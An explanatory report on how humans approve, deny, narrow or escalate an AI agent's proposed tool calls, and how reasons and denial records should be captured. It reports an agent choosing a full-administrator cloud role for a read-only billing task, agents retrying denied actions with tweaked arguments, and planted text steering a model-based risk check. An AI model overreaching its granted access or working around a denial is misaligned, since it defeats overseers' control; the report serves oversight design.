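# Recording Why Humans Deny, Modify or Escalate an AI Agent's Proposed Actions

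## What happens when a person reviews an agent's proposed action

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, drawing on a large international review of the field, describes an AI agent as a computer system that can plan, reason and use tools to carry out tasks in the real world. The tools are other software, such as a web browser, an email account, a payment system or the console a company uses to grant permissions. An agent with such tools can delete files and spend money. People have less control over what it does, and experts cited in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* warn that unreliability can then become a major problem. Many products therefore make the agent stop before certain actions and wait for a person's decision. The person may approve the action, refuse it, change it or pass the decision to someone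 else, and the software may ask for a reason.

### From proposal to decision

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives details such as which file to delete, whom to email or how much to pay. Other software then runs the operation and returns the result, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for Claude models. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and this repeats until the task is complete.

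This leaves a gap between the request and its execution, when software can hold the tool call while a person looks at it. (Some tools don't leave this gap. When Claude uses the web search that Anthropic runs on its own servers, the search has usually finished by the time the customer's application sees the request.) A tool call held this way is a proposed action, fully specified but not yet taken. The screen or message that shows it to a person is an approval prompt, and the person who decides is the reviewer. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they surveyed as of April 2026. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call.

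Suppose a company hires a contractor to check its cloud bills, and an employee tells an agent to give the contractor read-only access to billing. The agent proposes a tool call that would make the contractor an administrator of the company's cloud account. An administrator can read the bills, but can also delete servers, create users and change the payment details.

The software first checks the proposed action against prewritten rules. Some calls pass without human review, and a rule can also refuse a call before it reaches a person, as Anthropic notes of its own toolkit. A rule can depend on the details of a call as well as the tool it uses. For example, Neuron AI's *Tool Approval*, a guide to a framework for building agents, describes a rule that requires approval for a ticket purchase only if the amount is greater than 100. In the billing example, suppose the rule flags any call that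 grants an administrator role.

The software then saves the agent's state and pauses. In the *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) design, the saved state contains the tool's name, its arguments, the people or objects they refer to and a risk assessment, and the designated approver receives a request. The agent can take up other tasks while it waits, so a reviewer's reason may reach it after it has started something else. Neuron AI instead tells developers to lock the conversation until someone has decided on every pending action.

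Approval prompts vary a good deal in how much they show the reviewer. Wang and colleagues describe some that contain little more than "Allow this action?", some that show the raw command, and others that explain the risk or display the exact changes to a file. They write that people given the least detailed prompts are essentially guessing. A reviewer who sees only "Assign role to contractor?" cannot notice the problem with the billing request, and any reason they give will have as little detail as the prompt.

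After the reviewer decides, the agent resumes from the saved copy, so the arguments that run are the ones the reviewer approved. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes the same pattern. But LangChain, whose framework lets developers attach a condition to each pause, warns that the software evaluates the condition again on resuming. If the condition no longer calls for a pause, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a denial. A log could then show that someone denied an action that took place.

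### The decisions open to a reviewer

Products use different names for the reviewer's options, so what happens next to the proposed action is a more reliable guide to what each option means than its label.

| Decision | What happens next to the proposed action |
|---|---|
| Approval | It runs as the agent proposed it. |
| Denial | It does not run. |
| Modification | A changed version runs in its place. |
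| Narrowing | A changed version runs, and the only change is a shorter reach: fewer permissions, a lower amount, fewer targets or less time. |
| Escalation | It stays undecided while the decision passes to someone with more authority or knowledge. |
| Abstention | It stays undecided, because the reviewer has stated that they should not decide. |

Suppose three reviewers see the billing prompt. One denies the action and writes that the contractor needs to read invoices, but this role can delete servers. Another narrows it to a billing-viewer role that expires after seven days, because the contractor's work ends then. The third escalates it to the cloud account's owner and explains that only the owner may appoint administrators. Their reasons show, as their decisions alone would not, that they all had doubts about the administrator role and differed in what they knew about the contract or had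 the authority to do.

Something similar has happened at Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August post about the company's coding agent, describes an internal task to provide read-only billing access. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control at the root of the account, and an automated classifier that checks each tool call caught the mismatch. The post, which promotes the classifier, covers the incident in two sentences and adds only that in this and two other cases Claude either found a safer path or checked with the user. This brief account is enough to show that agents make this kind of mistake, but it contains no human reviewer's reason, and the three reasons above are still invented.

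An agent can continue its task after a person denies an action. Letta, a platform for building agents, sends an error back to the agent after a denial. The documentation for Qoder, a coding agent, advises adding a short reason to the denial so that the agent can choose another approach. Qoder also has a separate setting that stops the whole task. In the billing example, the denial leaves the contractor without access, and the agent can propose something better.

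Narrowing is a kind of modification, but the difference affects what a reviewer has to check. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) distinguishes the two by mechanism. Modifying rewrites the action itself, for example by replacing a sensitive identifier with a token, while narrowing lets the agent proceed with a strict subset of the permissions it had. Swapping the administrator role for the billing-viewer role therefore counts as narrowing only if an administrator could already do everything a billing viewer can. Halving a payment and sending it to a different supplier does not count, however small the payment, because the agent never proposed paying that supplier.

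Tallam uses "escalate" more broadly than the table does. The term covers both software first handing a decision to a person and one authority handing it to a higher one. Whoever receives the escalated action can respond with any of the other decisions, so the account owner might narrow the billing request and send it back.

Abstention is the response that systems most easily fail to record. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and agents share, has separate events for approval, rejection, override, abstention and escalation. Under CHAP, "I should not decide this" must look different in the record from silence or a timeout. A reviewer who is the contractor's sister, for example, has a good reason to abstain, but if she leaves the prompt unanswered, the log will look the same as if she had been away. Unlike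 an escalation, an abstention need not name anyone to take over, so somebody still has to find a reviewer who can.

Few approval prompts offer all of this. Wang and colleagues found that production systems most often let the reviewer allow or deny an action and save that choice for later, which turns a single decision into a standing rule. If those are the only options, a reviewer who wants the billing-viewer role has to deny the proposed action and write the narrower version in the reason. The same judgement then counts as a denial in one product and a narrowing in another, so denial rates are a poor basis for comparing products.

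### The reason for asking and the reason for deciding

An approval prompt often includes a reason for asking, which is easy to confuse with the reviewer's reason for deciding. Neuron AI keeps the two in separate fields. A developer supplies the reason for asking, such as that deleting a file is irreversible, through the rule that triggers the pause, usually long before anyone knows which file is involved. The reviewer then gives a reason for deciding that concerns the specific case. In an example from Neuron AI's guide, an email needs approval because it would reach people outside the workspace, and the reviewer refuses with "Do not email the whole team".

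The agent may also state a purpose for the action, but that statement can be wrong. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes testing it against facts the server holds. Software compares the tool, resource type, operation and destination in the agent's explanation with those in the request, and denies the call if they differ. If the agent in the billing example declared a read-only purpose while requesting an administrator role, this kind of check might catch the mismatch before a person had to.

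Neither the rule's reason nor the agent's can replace the reviewer's. "Grants administrator rights" explains why the prompt appeared, but it could accompany either an approval or a denial. If a hurried reviewer copies it into the reason box, the result is an empty reason, from which a later reader learns only the decision. The reviewer adds the judgement that reading invoices requires far less access than administrator rights provide.

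### Who reads the reason

The agent may read the reviewer's reason within moments of the decision. To choose its next step, it needs to know what was wrong and, if possible, what would be acceptable, so "Use the billing-viewer role" helps much more than "Too broad." Under *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent can also pass the reason on to its user, who may not be the reviewer and may be wondering why the contractor still has no access.

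A developer later reads the reviewer's recorded reason, probably alongside many others, to work out what to fix. Shahid and colleagues argue that repeated overrides can reveal unclear thresholds or missing rules, and that persistent ones show where an agent's behaviour departs from human judgement. If reviewers keep narrowing administrator roles to viewer roles, the fault may lie in how the tool describes its roles to the model. To find such faults, the developer needs reasons that can be compared across cases and are detailed enough to distinguish a poor proposal from a poor rule. Shahid and colleagues also warn against treating overrides as ground truth, since reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. Their protocol is still a draft, and they list empirical evaluation as future work.

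An auditor may open the record years later, when nobody runs that version of the agent any more and the reviewer has left the company and cannot be asked to elaborate. A note such as "Same problem as this morning" may be clear to a colleague that day but is useless to the auditor. Shahid and colleagues want a record to show, among other things, who delegated the task, which version of the agent produced the proposal, what a person changed, why, and under which policy.

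One sentence will not always serve all of these readers. "Use the billing-viewer role" gives the agent all it needs, but the auditor has to guess why the reviewer chose that role. If the reviewer cites only the company's access policy, that might satisfy the auditor, but the agent would have nothing to try next.

### What hospitals can and cannot teach

Evidence on the reasons people give for stopping agents is scarce, but hospitals have longer experience with a similar prompt, the medication alert. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may interrupt with an alert that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is too high. The doctor can override the alert, which *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* defines as not changing the order as the alert suggests. Many systems then prompt the doctor for a reason, usually through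 a menu with some room for free text. The menu in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, had eleven options. Overrides are routine, at rates that can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

Clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts are much the same from place to place. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, lists the most common reasons for overriding drug interaction alerts, including "will monitor as recommended", "will adjust the dose as recommended" and the patient having tolerated the combination before. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overrides in primary care, "will monitor as recommended" accounted for 43.9%. Recording a reason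 did not guarantee a sound decision. The study classified 158 of the overrides as inappropriate, and most of these must have had a reason code, because the four most frequent codes, one of which was "other", account for 478 of the 496 overrides.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many physicians who had apparently heeded an alert prescribed the same thing again, so the study counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. An agent can similarly retry a denied action as a new tool call with slightly different arguments, and someone who looks only at the original denial will miss the retry.

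The comparison has a serious limit because the roles are reversed. In the hospital, a clinician proposes an action, the computer issues a warning, and the clinician overrides it in order to act. The reasons that *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* collected are therefore reasons for continuing with the drug. When an agent proposes the action, the person who gives a reason is usually stopping it, and "Will monitor" makes no sense as a reason for a denial. The closest equivalent is a reviewer's reason for approving a risky action despite a warning, but Neuron AI's framework, for example, has no place to put a comment on an approval.

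Clinicians and reviewers of agents also have different incentives. A clinician has already decided what to do, and the reason box is the last obstacle, so the quickest entry is tempting. A reviewer who denies an action has usually broken a habit of approving (Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code) and knows that the agent may act on what they write. Reviewers might therefore give better reasons, but the hospital studies cannot show whether they do. Those studies are a safer guide to how busy people treat a menu and a text box that interrupt their work than to which reasons a reviewer of agents will have.

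## Deciding when to ask for a reason

Writing a reason takes a reviewer time, and most approval prompts concern routine actions that nobody will look at again, so whoever sets up the agent has to choose which decisions need one. They can make the reason optional. Qoder does this, advising people to add a short reason when they deny an action. A stricter design requires a reason whenever the reviewer does anything other than let the action run as the agent proposed it. A team can also set a risk level and require a reason for every decision above it, including approvals.

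If reasons are optional, a reviewer can deny the prompt to make the billing contractor an administrator without writing anything. If only departures from approval need a reason, she has to explain her denial, while a colleague who approves the same request only has to click once. If the risk level determines when a reason is required, and administrator roles are covered, both have to write one.

### When reasons are optional

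Pull requests on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code, give some idea of how often people explain their decisions voluntarily. A pull request is a set of changes that a person or coding agent proposes to a project's code. Someone then either merges it or closes it, and whoever closes it doesn't have to leave a comment.

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, examined 654 rejected pull requests, with 109 drawn at random from each of five coding agents and from human developers. Two annotators separately read each discussion to identify the main reason for rejection, then discussed their disagreements. They found no clear feedback for 67.9% of the pull requests. The rate was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for humans, so the lack of feedback was not specific to agents. It varied much more among agents, from 49.5% for Devin and Claude Code to 82.6%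 for OpenAI Codex and Cursor.

Reviewers were responsible for only part of this silence. Nakashima and colleagues counted any pull request that closed without a merge as rejected, even if its own author had withdrawn it. One of the filters they recommend for unexplained cases removes pull requests that the author closed within seven days, which suggests that withdrawals make up a good part of the total. Some of those authors were people trying out an agent. A developer who discards her own agent's work is much like a reviewer who denies an agent's action, because she knows what was wrong but sees nobody to tell.

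Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied security-related changes, where a missing reason matters more. From 33,596 pull requests by agents, they selected 1,047 that contained security keywords, then used a language model to discard false matches, which left 675. Of these, 219 had closed without a merge. Two of the researchers labelled all 219 independently and agreed almost completely. They found no explanation for 38.8%. Another 12.3% had lapsed through inactivity, and 5.0% had comments too ambiguous to reveal a reason.

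Rabbi and colleagues compare their 38.8% without feedback with 63.7% in an earlier study of agents' pull requests in general, and conclude that security changes get somewhat more feedback. People may well explain more when more is at stake, but the gap may have little to do with security, because the share without feedback depends heavily on the agent and the studies contain different mixes of agents. Nakashima and colleagues used the same public dataset as Rabbi and colleagues, so their two results are not independent. Even on the lower figure, about two in five of the agents' rejected security fixes have no explanation.

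The reasons people volunteer are probably not a fair sample either. A reviewer is more likely to explain a surprising mistake than the fifth repeat of a familiar one. If so, the agent's most common fault could have fewer recorded reasons than rarer faults.

A company can ask more of reviewers it pays than an open-source project can ask of volunteers, so its reviewers might omit reasons less often than those in the pull-request studies. Still, those studies make it hard to assume that reviewers will fill in an empty reason box without being prompted.

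### How much attention an approval prompt gets

Requiring a reason is only useful if the person used some judgement in making the decision, and there are grounds to doubt that people usually do. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate for prompts and described an "approval fatigue" in which people gradually stop paying close attention.

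A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that reviewers are inattentive. If 97 of every 100 proposed actions are harmless, an attentive reviewer will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The figure for plans is also ambiguous, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different one, but it does show that the same people will reject proposals when they have something substantial to read.

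Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a plainly dangerous command, which would not run whatever the tester clicked. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, the classifier behind Claude Code's "auto mode", blocked 89% of the same commands.

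Anthropic published these results to defend making that automated reviewer the default in place of manual approval. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, and people might read more carefully when their own code is at risk. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people and is weaker evidence of fatigue than a decline within the same people would be. Still, even if reviewers guarding their own work caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would miss more than half of them.

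Anthropic also studied sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed from those who didn't, or given their agents different work.

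The 910 testers who approved the dangerous command matter more for recording reasons than the 143 who refused it. A rule that required reasons only for departures from the agent's proposal would have collected 143 explanations of a correct decision and no explanations of the 910 mistaken approvals. Asking all 1,053 testers for a reason might have made some of the 910 reconsider, but it might also have produced several hundred entries reading "fine", a problem discussed under "When the recorded reasons say nothing".

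### What the reasons cost

Suppose a company's agents raise 1,000 approval prompts a day, 50 of which are above the company's risk level. Suppose also that reviewers deny 3% of all prompts, the same rate as in Claude Code, and that a reason takes 20 seconds to write.

| Rule | Reasons a day | Time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Denials only | 30 | 10 minutes |
| Every decision above the risk level | 50 | about 17 minutes |
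| Every decision above the risk level, plus all denials | 50 to 80 | about 17 to 27 minutes |
| Every decision | 1,000 | 5.6 hours |

Requiring a reason for every decision is not feasible at this volume. A single reviewer handling all 1,000 prompts in an eight-hour day would have just under 29 seconds for each, and writing the reason would leave less than 9 seconds to read the prompt and decide. Requiring reasons based on risk level would take little more time than requiring them only for denials, provided that it selects only about 50 prompts.

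Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives advice on how to draw that line in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Read-only operations go ahead without review, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. The level of review depends on the type of action, the resource it affects, and circumstances such as the time of day or a recent anomaly. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision on the level. If a language model decided it from the same material the agent reads, an attacker could plant text there that leads the model to rate a dangerous request as harmless. In the billing example, a rule that checks for administrator roles is enough, and text in an email cannot change its result.

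A companion page, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk actions alone, tells an operator about medium-risk ones as it proceeds, and waits for approval before taking the rest. Developers should log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the rationale and the time. Reviewers therefore need to give reasons for approvals as well as denials, but the tiers keep the number of reasons manageable.

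AWS offers this as engineering advice, without supporting measurements. Its warning that reviewing every action leads to "rubber-stamp approvals" fits Anthropic's results. But reducing the number of prompts will not be enough to make people careful, since even the testers who encountered the dangerous command early in a session missed it about five times out of six.

The table also omits how people avoid prompts they find tiresome. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without review, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These people were avoiding only a click, so if each click also required a written sentence, more people would presumably bypass review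 and give no reasons at all.

This makes the standing rule a good place to ask for a reason, whichever design a team adopts. AWS points out that with such a rule, people exercise judgement when they grant the permission rather than at each action. AWS would limit each grant to a specific command, kind of input or resource, exclude riskier operations or require someone to reconfirm them periodically, and let people audit and revoke every grant. The team can ask for the reason when the permission is granted, too. A twenty-second explanation of why an agent may assign the billing-viewer role without asking could cover hundreds of later actions.

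### Whether having to give a reason changes the decision

Requiring a reason may also affect what people decide. The best evidence comes from a medical trial of prompts. These differ from the alerts described earlier because the researchers wanted them to change what doctors did.

*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The trial tested three ways to reduce antibiotic prescriptions that went against guidelines, for adults with illnesses such as acute bronchitis and influenza. One intervention, "accountable justification", prompted clinicians to write a justification for prescribing an antibiotic. Another suggested alternative treatments on the screen. The third, "peer comparison", sent clinicians a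 monthly email that compared their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers. Each clinician received one or more of these interventions, or none.

All the groups, including the control group, received education about the guidelines, and inappropriate prescribing fell in all of them over 18 months. It fell significantly further among clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions and among those who received the comparisons. The on-screen suggestions of alternatives made no significant difference.

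The effect of the justification prompts faded after they were removed. *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) tracked prescribing for 12 months after the interventions stopped. According to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, CIDRAP's news report on the follow-up, the prescribing rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group, and the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. The peer comparison group's rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed significantly below the control group's.

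Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the emails might have made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image. All the clinicians were volunteers, and the follow-up lasted only a year. Even so, a team that requires reasons for a month to teach its reviewers good habits should not count on those habits lasting after it drops the requirement.

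Forecasting looks closer to reviewing an agent, because a person starts with a computer's proposal and may change it. Earlier research had found that people made unnecessary changes to reliable statistical forecasts and ignored others that would have been a good starting point. Goodwin (2000) tested three remedies in an experiment: making the computer's forecast the default, so that people had to ask explicitly to change it; requiring people to record a reason for a change; and asking for the size of the adjustment instead of a whole new forecast. The explicit request and the recorded reason both led people to make better use of the forecasts, and accuracy improved. Asking for the size of the adjustment was less successful.

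The explicit request worked even though it required only an extra step and no explanation. A required reason may work partly by making people think and partly by making a change more trouble, and this experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. The extra trouble was useful because the forecasters changed too much. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found the same kind of excessive adjustment at four companies. Anthropic's testers departed too little from the agent's proposals, and a rule that discouraged changes would have made this worse.

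Poland's job centres had a similar rule. From 2014 they used software that scored unemployed people on 24 items of data and placed each person in one of three categories, which determined the help they could apply for. *Profiling the unemployed* explains that the software was supposed to advise while a clerk made the final decision. Clerks did not have to justify keeping the software's category. They could in theory change it, but the software recorded the change and they were supposed to type in a justification, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

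Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer's decision as final. Others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the category to suit what the unemployed person expected. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the system, contains a similar account.

The typed justification can't be blamed for all of this. Niklas notes that the rules made a category difficult to change in any case, and that clerks' use of the system depended on their institution, their competence and their own preferences. These accounts also include no comparison with job centres where clerks could change a category freely, so they don't show how many more clerks would have disagreed if they hadn't had to type anything. The Polish case does show that clerks can leave a nominal power to overrule a computer largely unused in a system where only disagreement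 needs a reason.

### When a denial takes more work than an approval

These cases fit the idea that people make a choice less often when it takes more effort. Meeker and colleagues added effort to writing prescriptions that guidelines advised against, and Goodwin added it to changes that forecasters made too readily. A rule that requires reasons only for denials adds effort to a decision that people already make too rarely, judging by Anthropic's testers.

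Suppose a reviewer spends five seconds on a prompt before clicking. Approving the administrator role takes five seconds, but denying it takes 25 because the reviewer must also write a sentence explaining why. Someone who is sure that the role is wrong will write the sentence. Someone with only a vague doubt, which may be all that a terse prompt allows, has an incentive to approve. Denial is already less convenient, since it holds up the task and the agent may soon return with another proposal to review. Ten extra minutes a day seems small to the company, but only the reviewers who deny proposals spend that time.

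Some reviewers will also stop an action without filling in the box, by letting the prompt expire or shutting down the session, and the log will then contain no denial. None of the researchers above tested a reason requirement at an agent's approval prompt, so the number of denials it would deter or hide is unknown. But it can be expected to reduce the number of recorded denials, and several changes might counter that effect.

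The most direct option is to require a reason for both approvals and denials above the risk level. Approving the administrator role then takes as much writing as denying it, and puts the approver in roughly the position of a doctor justifying an antibiotic. A reviewer who has to write why a contractor needs to be able to delete servers may realise that the contractor doesn't. Below the risk level, though, requiring a reason for denial would still make denial slower, so reasons there are better left optional or made very quick to give.

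A team could go further and require a reason only for approving a high-risk action, leaving denial as a single click. This is the closest match to the antibiotic trial, but guidelines had already established that the prescriptions in the trial were inappropriate, whereas many high-risk actions are what the user wants. Reviewers might deny legitimate actions to avoid writing a reason. Judging by the pull-request studies, the agent and its developers would also lose most of the explanations for denials. The requirement might still be worthwhile for actions like deleting a production database, where a wrong approval does far more damage than a wrong denial.

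The system could also let the denial take effect at once and ask for the reason afterwards. A reviewer with doubts could then stop the action without explaining first, and a busy one could postpone the explanation, much as doctors could with the deferral option in a kidney-disease alert trial described under "Reason codes and free text". But the agent may need the reason immediately to choose its next step. A reviewer who explains 30 denials at the end of the day will also have forgotten some of them, and if nobody follows up, giving a reason becomes optional again.

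Making reasons quicker to give narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Rabbi and colleagues suggest a brief tag such as "risk", "test" or "design", which might take two seconds instead of 20. A developer could count these tags, but an agent that received "risk" in answer to its administrator request would still have to guess that the billing-viewer role was acceptable.

Approvals below the risk level also need some attention, because a rule may have put a dangerous action in the wrong tier. Asking for a reason on one in 50 of them, chosen at random, would add 18 or 19 reasons a day in the earlier example, or roughly six minutes of writing. A sample that small would seldom catch a particular mistake, but it would give developers some idea of what reviewers think they are approving.

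Peer comparison adds no work to individual prompts, and among the clinicians its effect lasted longer than that of required justifications. A company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, and send each reviewer a monthly note comparing how many they caught with the best results on the team. The note should not compare raw denial rates, because a reviewer could raise theirs by refusing harmless actions.

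A sensible starting point for most teams is to require a reason for every decision above a carefully chosen risk level and for every new standing rule, and to offer an optional tag for denials below that level. This recommendation is based on analogies with doctors, forecasters and clerks. A company could test it with planted commands by randomly assigning reviewers to different rules about when to give a reason, then comparing how many dangerous commands each group catches. It could also count wrongful denials, expired prompts and new standing rules.

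Such a test would need roughly 1,250 planted commands under each rule to detect a fall in the catch rate from 13.6% to 10%, by the usual statistical conventions. That is more than Anthropic used in its whole study. Twenty reviewers who each saw one planted command a week would need well over a year to review that many for a single rule. The companies that make agents have enough users to run the comparison much faster.

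## What a denial record should contain

Details left out of a denial record may be impossible to recover later, because a denied action may leave no other trace, while an approved action usually leaves evidence such as a changed file or a sent email. Claude Code, for example, logs one event when someone decides on a tool call and another when the tool finishes, so a denied call never gets the second event.

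Two published formats are useful starting points. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log for AI agents. It is an internet-draft, a working document written by one person and posted on the site of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted the proposal and asks people to cite such drafts only as "work in progress". Microsoft's training module *Configure audit workflows for regulated decisions* describes the records of Adventure Works, an invented company whose agents handle returns and refunds, and shows one record in full. Neither format is specifically for denials, and both lack fields that a denial needs.

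### Fields that software can fill in

A record needs IDs for itself, the tool call, the session and the user's request, so that a reader can tell which event it describes and what that event belongs to. Without the request ID, a retry looks like an unrelated event. Claude Code gives each user prompt an ID and attaches it to every event until the next prompt, so one search would find both the administrator request and whatever the agent tried afterwards. A separate draft on the IETF's site also treats these links as essential, and would connect intent, delegation, authorization and execution.

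The record needs three times: when the software sent the prompt, when it appeared on the reviewer's screen and when the reviewer decided. Microsoft's example has only two. The case starts at 14:32:18, the approver decides at 16:15:42, and the record gives the whole interval, 103 minutes, as the review duration. The approver may have studied the case for an hour, or opened it at 16:15 and decided immediately. Microsoft's monthly report uses average review time to judge how thorough approvers are, so an approver who leaves requests unopened for hours would score well. Even the time on screen is only an upper limit on reading time, since the reviewer may leave the prompt open while away.

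The agent and model versions help a developer work out whether the current agent would make the same mistake. The record needs both because a company can change either the agent's instructions or the model without changing the other. Sharif requires the agent's version in every record but makes the model's optional. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, lists the model, software version and approval settings among the details that Codex automatically attaches to its logs.

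The exact tool and arguments show what the reviewer refused. Recording only "Assign role" would not show what was wrong with the billing request, because the only error was the role it named. But arguments can contain passwords or personal data, and Claude Code leaves them out unless someone turns on a setting. Even with that setting on, Anthropic's documentation lists only the server and tool names for a denied call to a tool that the customer has connected through the Model Context Protocol. The full arguments go into the event for finished calls.

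Sharif would store a hash of the arguments, a fixed-length code computed from them. Anyone who still has the arguments can check them against the hash, but an auditor can't read the word "administrator" from it. Under the draft, companies that need the raw data are to keep it in a separate system with access controls, linked by the record's ID. A denial record depends on that system, because without it an auditor who reads "this role can delete servers" can't tell which role is meant.

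A decision record should include the agent's stated purpose so that reviewers can tell whether the agent misunderstood the task or chose a poor way of doing it. If the agent wrote "let the contractor check the cloud bills", it understood the task but chose the wrong role. If it wrote "set up a new administrator", it misread the request, and the developer has a different fault to fix. OpenAI (2026) says ordinary security logs mostly show events such as a process starting or a file changing, so investigators have to work out the intent. OpenAI therefore examines the user's original request alongside the approval decisions and tool results. A decision record should also keep the original request, since the agent's account of its purpose can be wrong.

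Judging a decision fairly requires knowing what the reviewer saw. Microsoft imagines an approver who, at 11 pm after a long day, approves a return without noticing that the customer already has a refund through another channel. The approver may have missed the earlier refund in the prompt, or the prompt may not have shown it, in which case the prompt needs fixing and training the approver won't help. Microsoft wants records to capture the context that reviewers looked at, but its example has no field for this and lists only the data behind the agent's recommendation. Software could save a copy of the prompt, including any details the reviewer opened.

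A denial record should contain the reviewer's role and authority, so that an auditor can check whether they were entitled to decide. To avoid real names, Sharif recommends a pseudonym or a role, and Microsoft stores a hashed identity. A company can use a hashed identity to count one person's decisions, but not to find out what that person could authorise. The software should copy the role and its limits from the company's permission system when the reviewer decides, because the reviewer may have a different job by the time of an audit.

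None of these fields takes up the reviewer's time, and the records are small. Sharif estimates that a record with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes. The 1,000 prompts a day in the earlier example would therefore need at most about two megabytes a day, plus the saved copies of the prompts.

### Fields that the reviewer has to supply

The record has to show that a person made the decision and what they clicked. Claude Code logs "accept" or "reject" with a source, which shows whether the user chose "No", the user dismissed the prompt without answering, or a rule in the settings decided. These distinctions are easy to lose. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code also logged failed permission requests as a user's "No", so a technical fault looked like human judgement. In sessions without the usual interactive screen, a call that matches a saved deny rule still gets the same label as a new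 "No" from the user. In its Cowork agent, Anthropic now distinguishes actions the automated reviewer blocked from actions denied because the automated check couldn't run.

A reason code lets a developer count how many denials had the same kind of problem. It should come with the version of the code list, which software can add. Suppose a company replaces "too much access" with "role too broad" and "access lasts too long" in March. The old code's count then falls to zero, although the agent hasn't changed. (The design of such lists is covered under "Reason codes and free text".)

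The free-text reason explains what was wrong with a particular request. "The contractor needs to read invoices, but this role can delete servers" does this better than "Too much access", which would fit thousands of requests. Sharif wants to keep personal data out of the log, but reviewers could enter a contractor's name or details of the contractor's illness in a text box, so the prompt should include a request to leave such details out.

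A policy reference shows whether the reviewer applied a rule or used their own judgement. It needs a version number, as in Microsoft's example "return_policy_v5", because an auditor has to judge the decision by the policy in force at the time. Software can suggest the policy that triggered the prompt, but the reviewer may have relied on a different one, or on none. Recording "none" is also useful, because a series of sensible denials without a policy suggests the company needs to write one.

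The reviewer should also state what would make the action acceptable, such as a different role, a missing document or the account owner's agreement, or state that nothing would. Without this information, a developer who wants to correct the agent has an example of a wrong action but doesn't know what the agent should have done instead.

The reviewer also has to indicate whether the denial covers only this case or becomes a standing rule. Someone who thinks "no administrator roles for contractors, ever" and someone who thinks "not for this contractor" click the same button. Claude Code's log distinguishes a temporary approval from one that the user saves as a rule, but it records every "No" with the same value. "This case only" is the safer default, because a mistaken standing rule can block legitimate work long after people have forgotten it. If the reviewer creates a rule, the record should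 link to it, and the rule should include its own reason. OpenAI's rules for Codex include reasons; one that lets the agent view pull requests has the justification "Allows read-only GitHub PR inspection via gh CLI."

### When to write the record

Sharif's August 2026 revision requires software to record a denied decision before the action would have run. Developers who had built software to the March version, which had no such rule, pointed out that a log written after the event could meet every requirement and still give no evidence that a check had stopped anything. Each record now has a label showing whether the software wrote it before, during or after execution, and a denied decision with any label except "before" fails validation.

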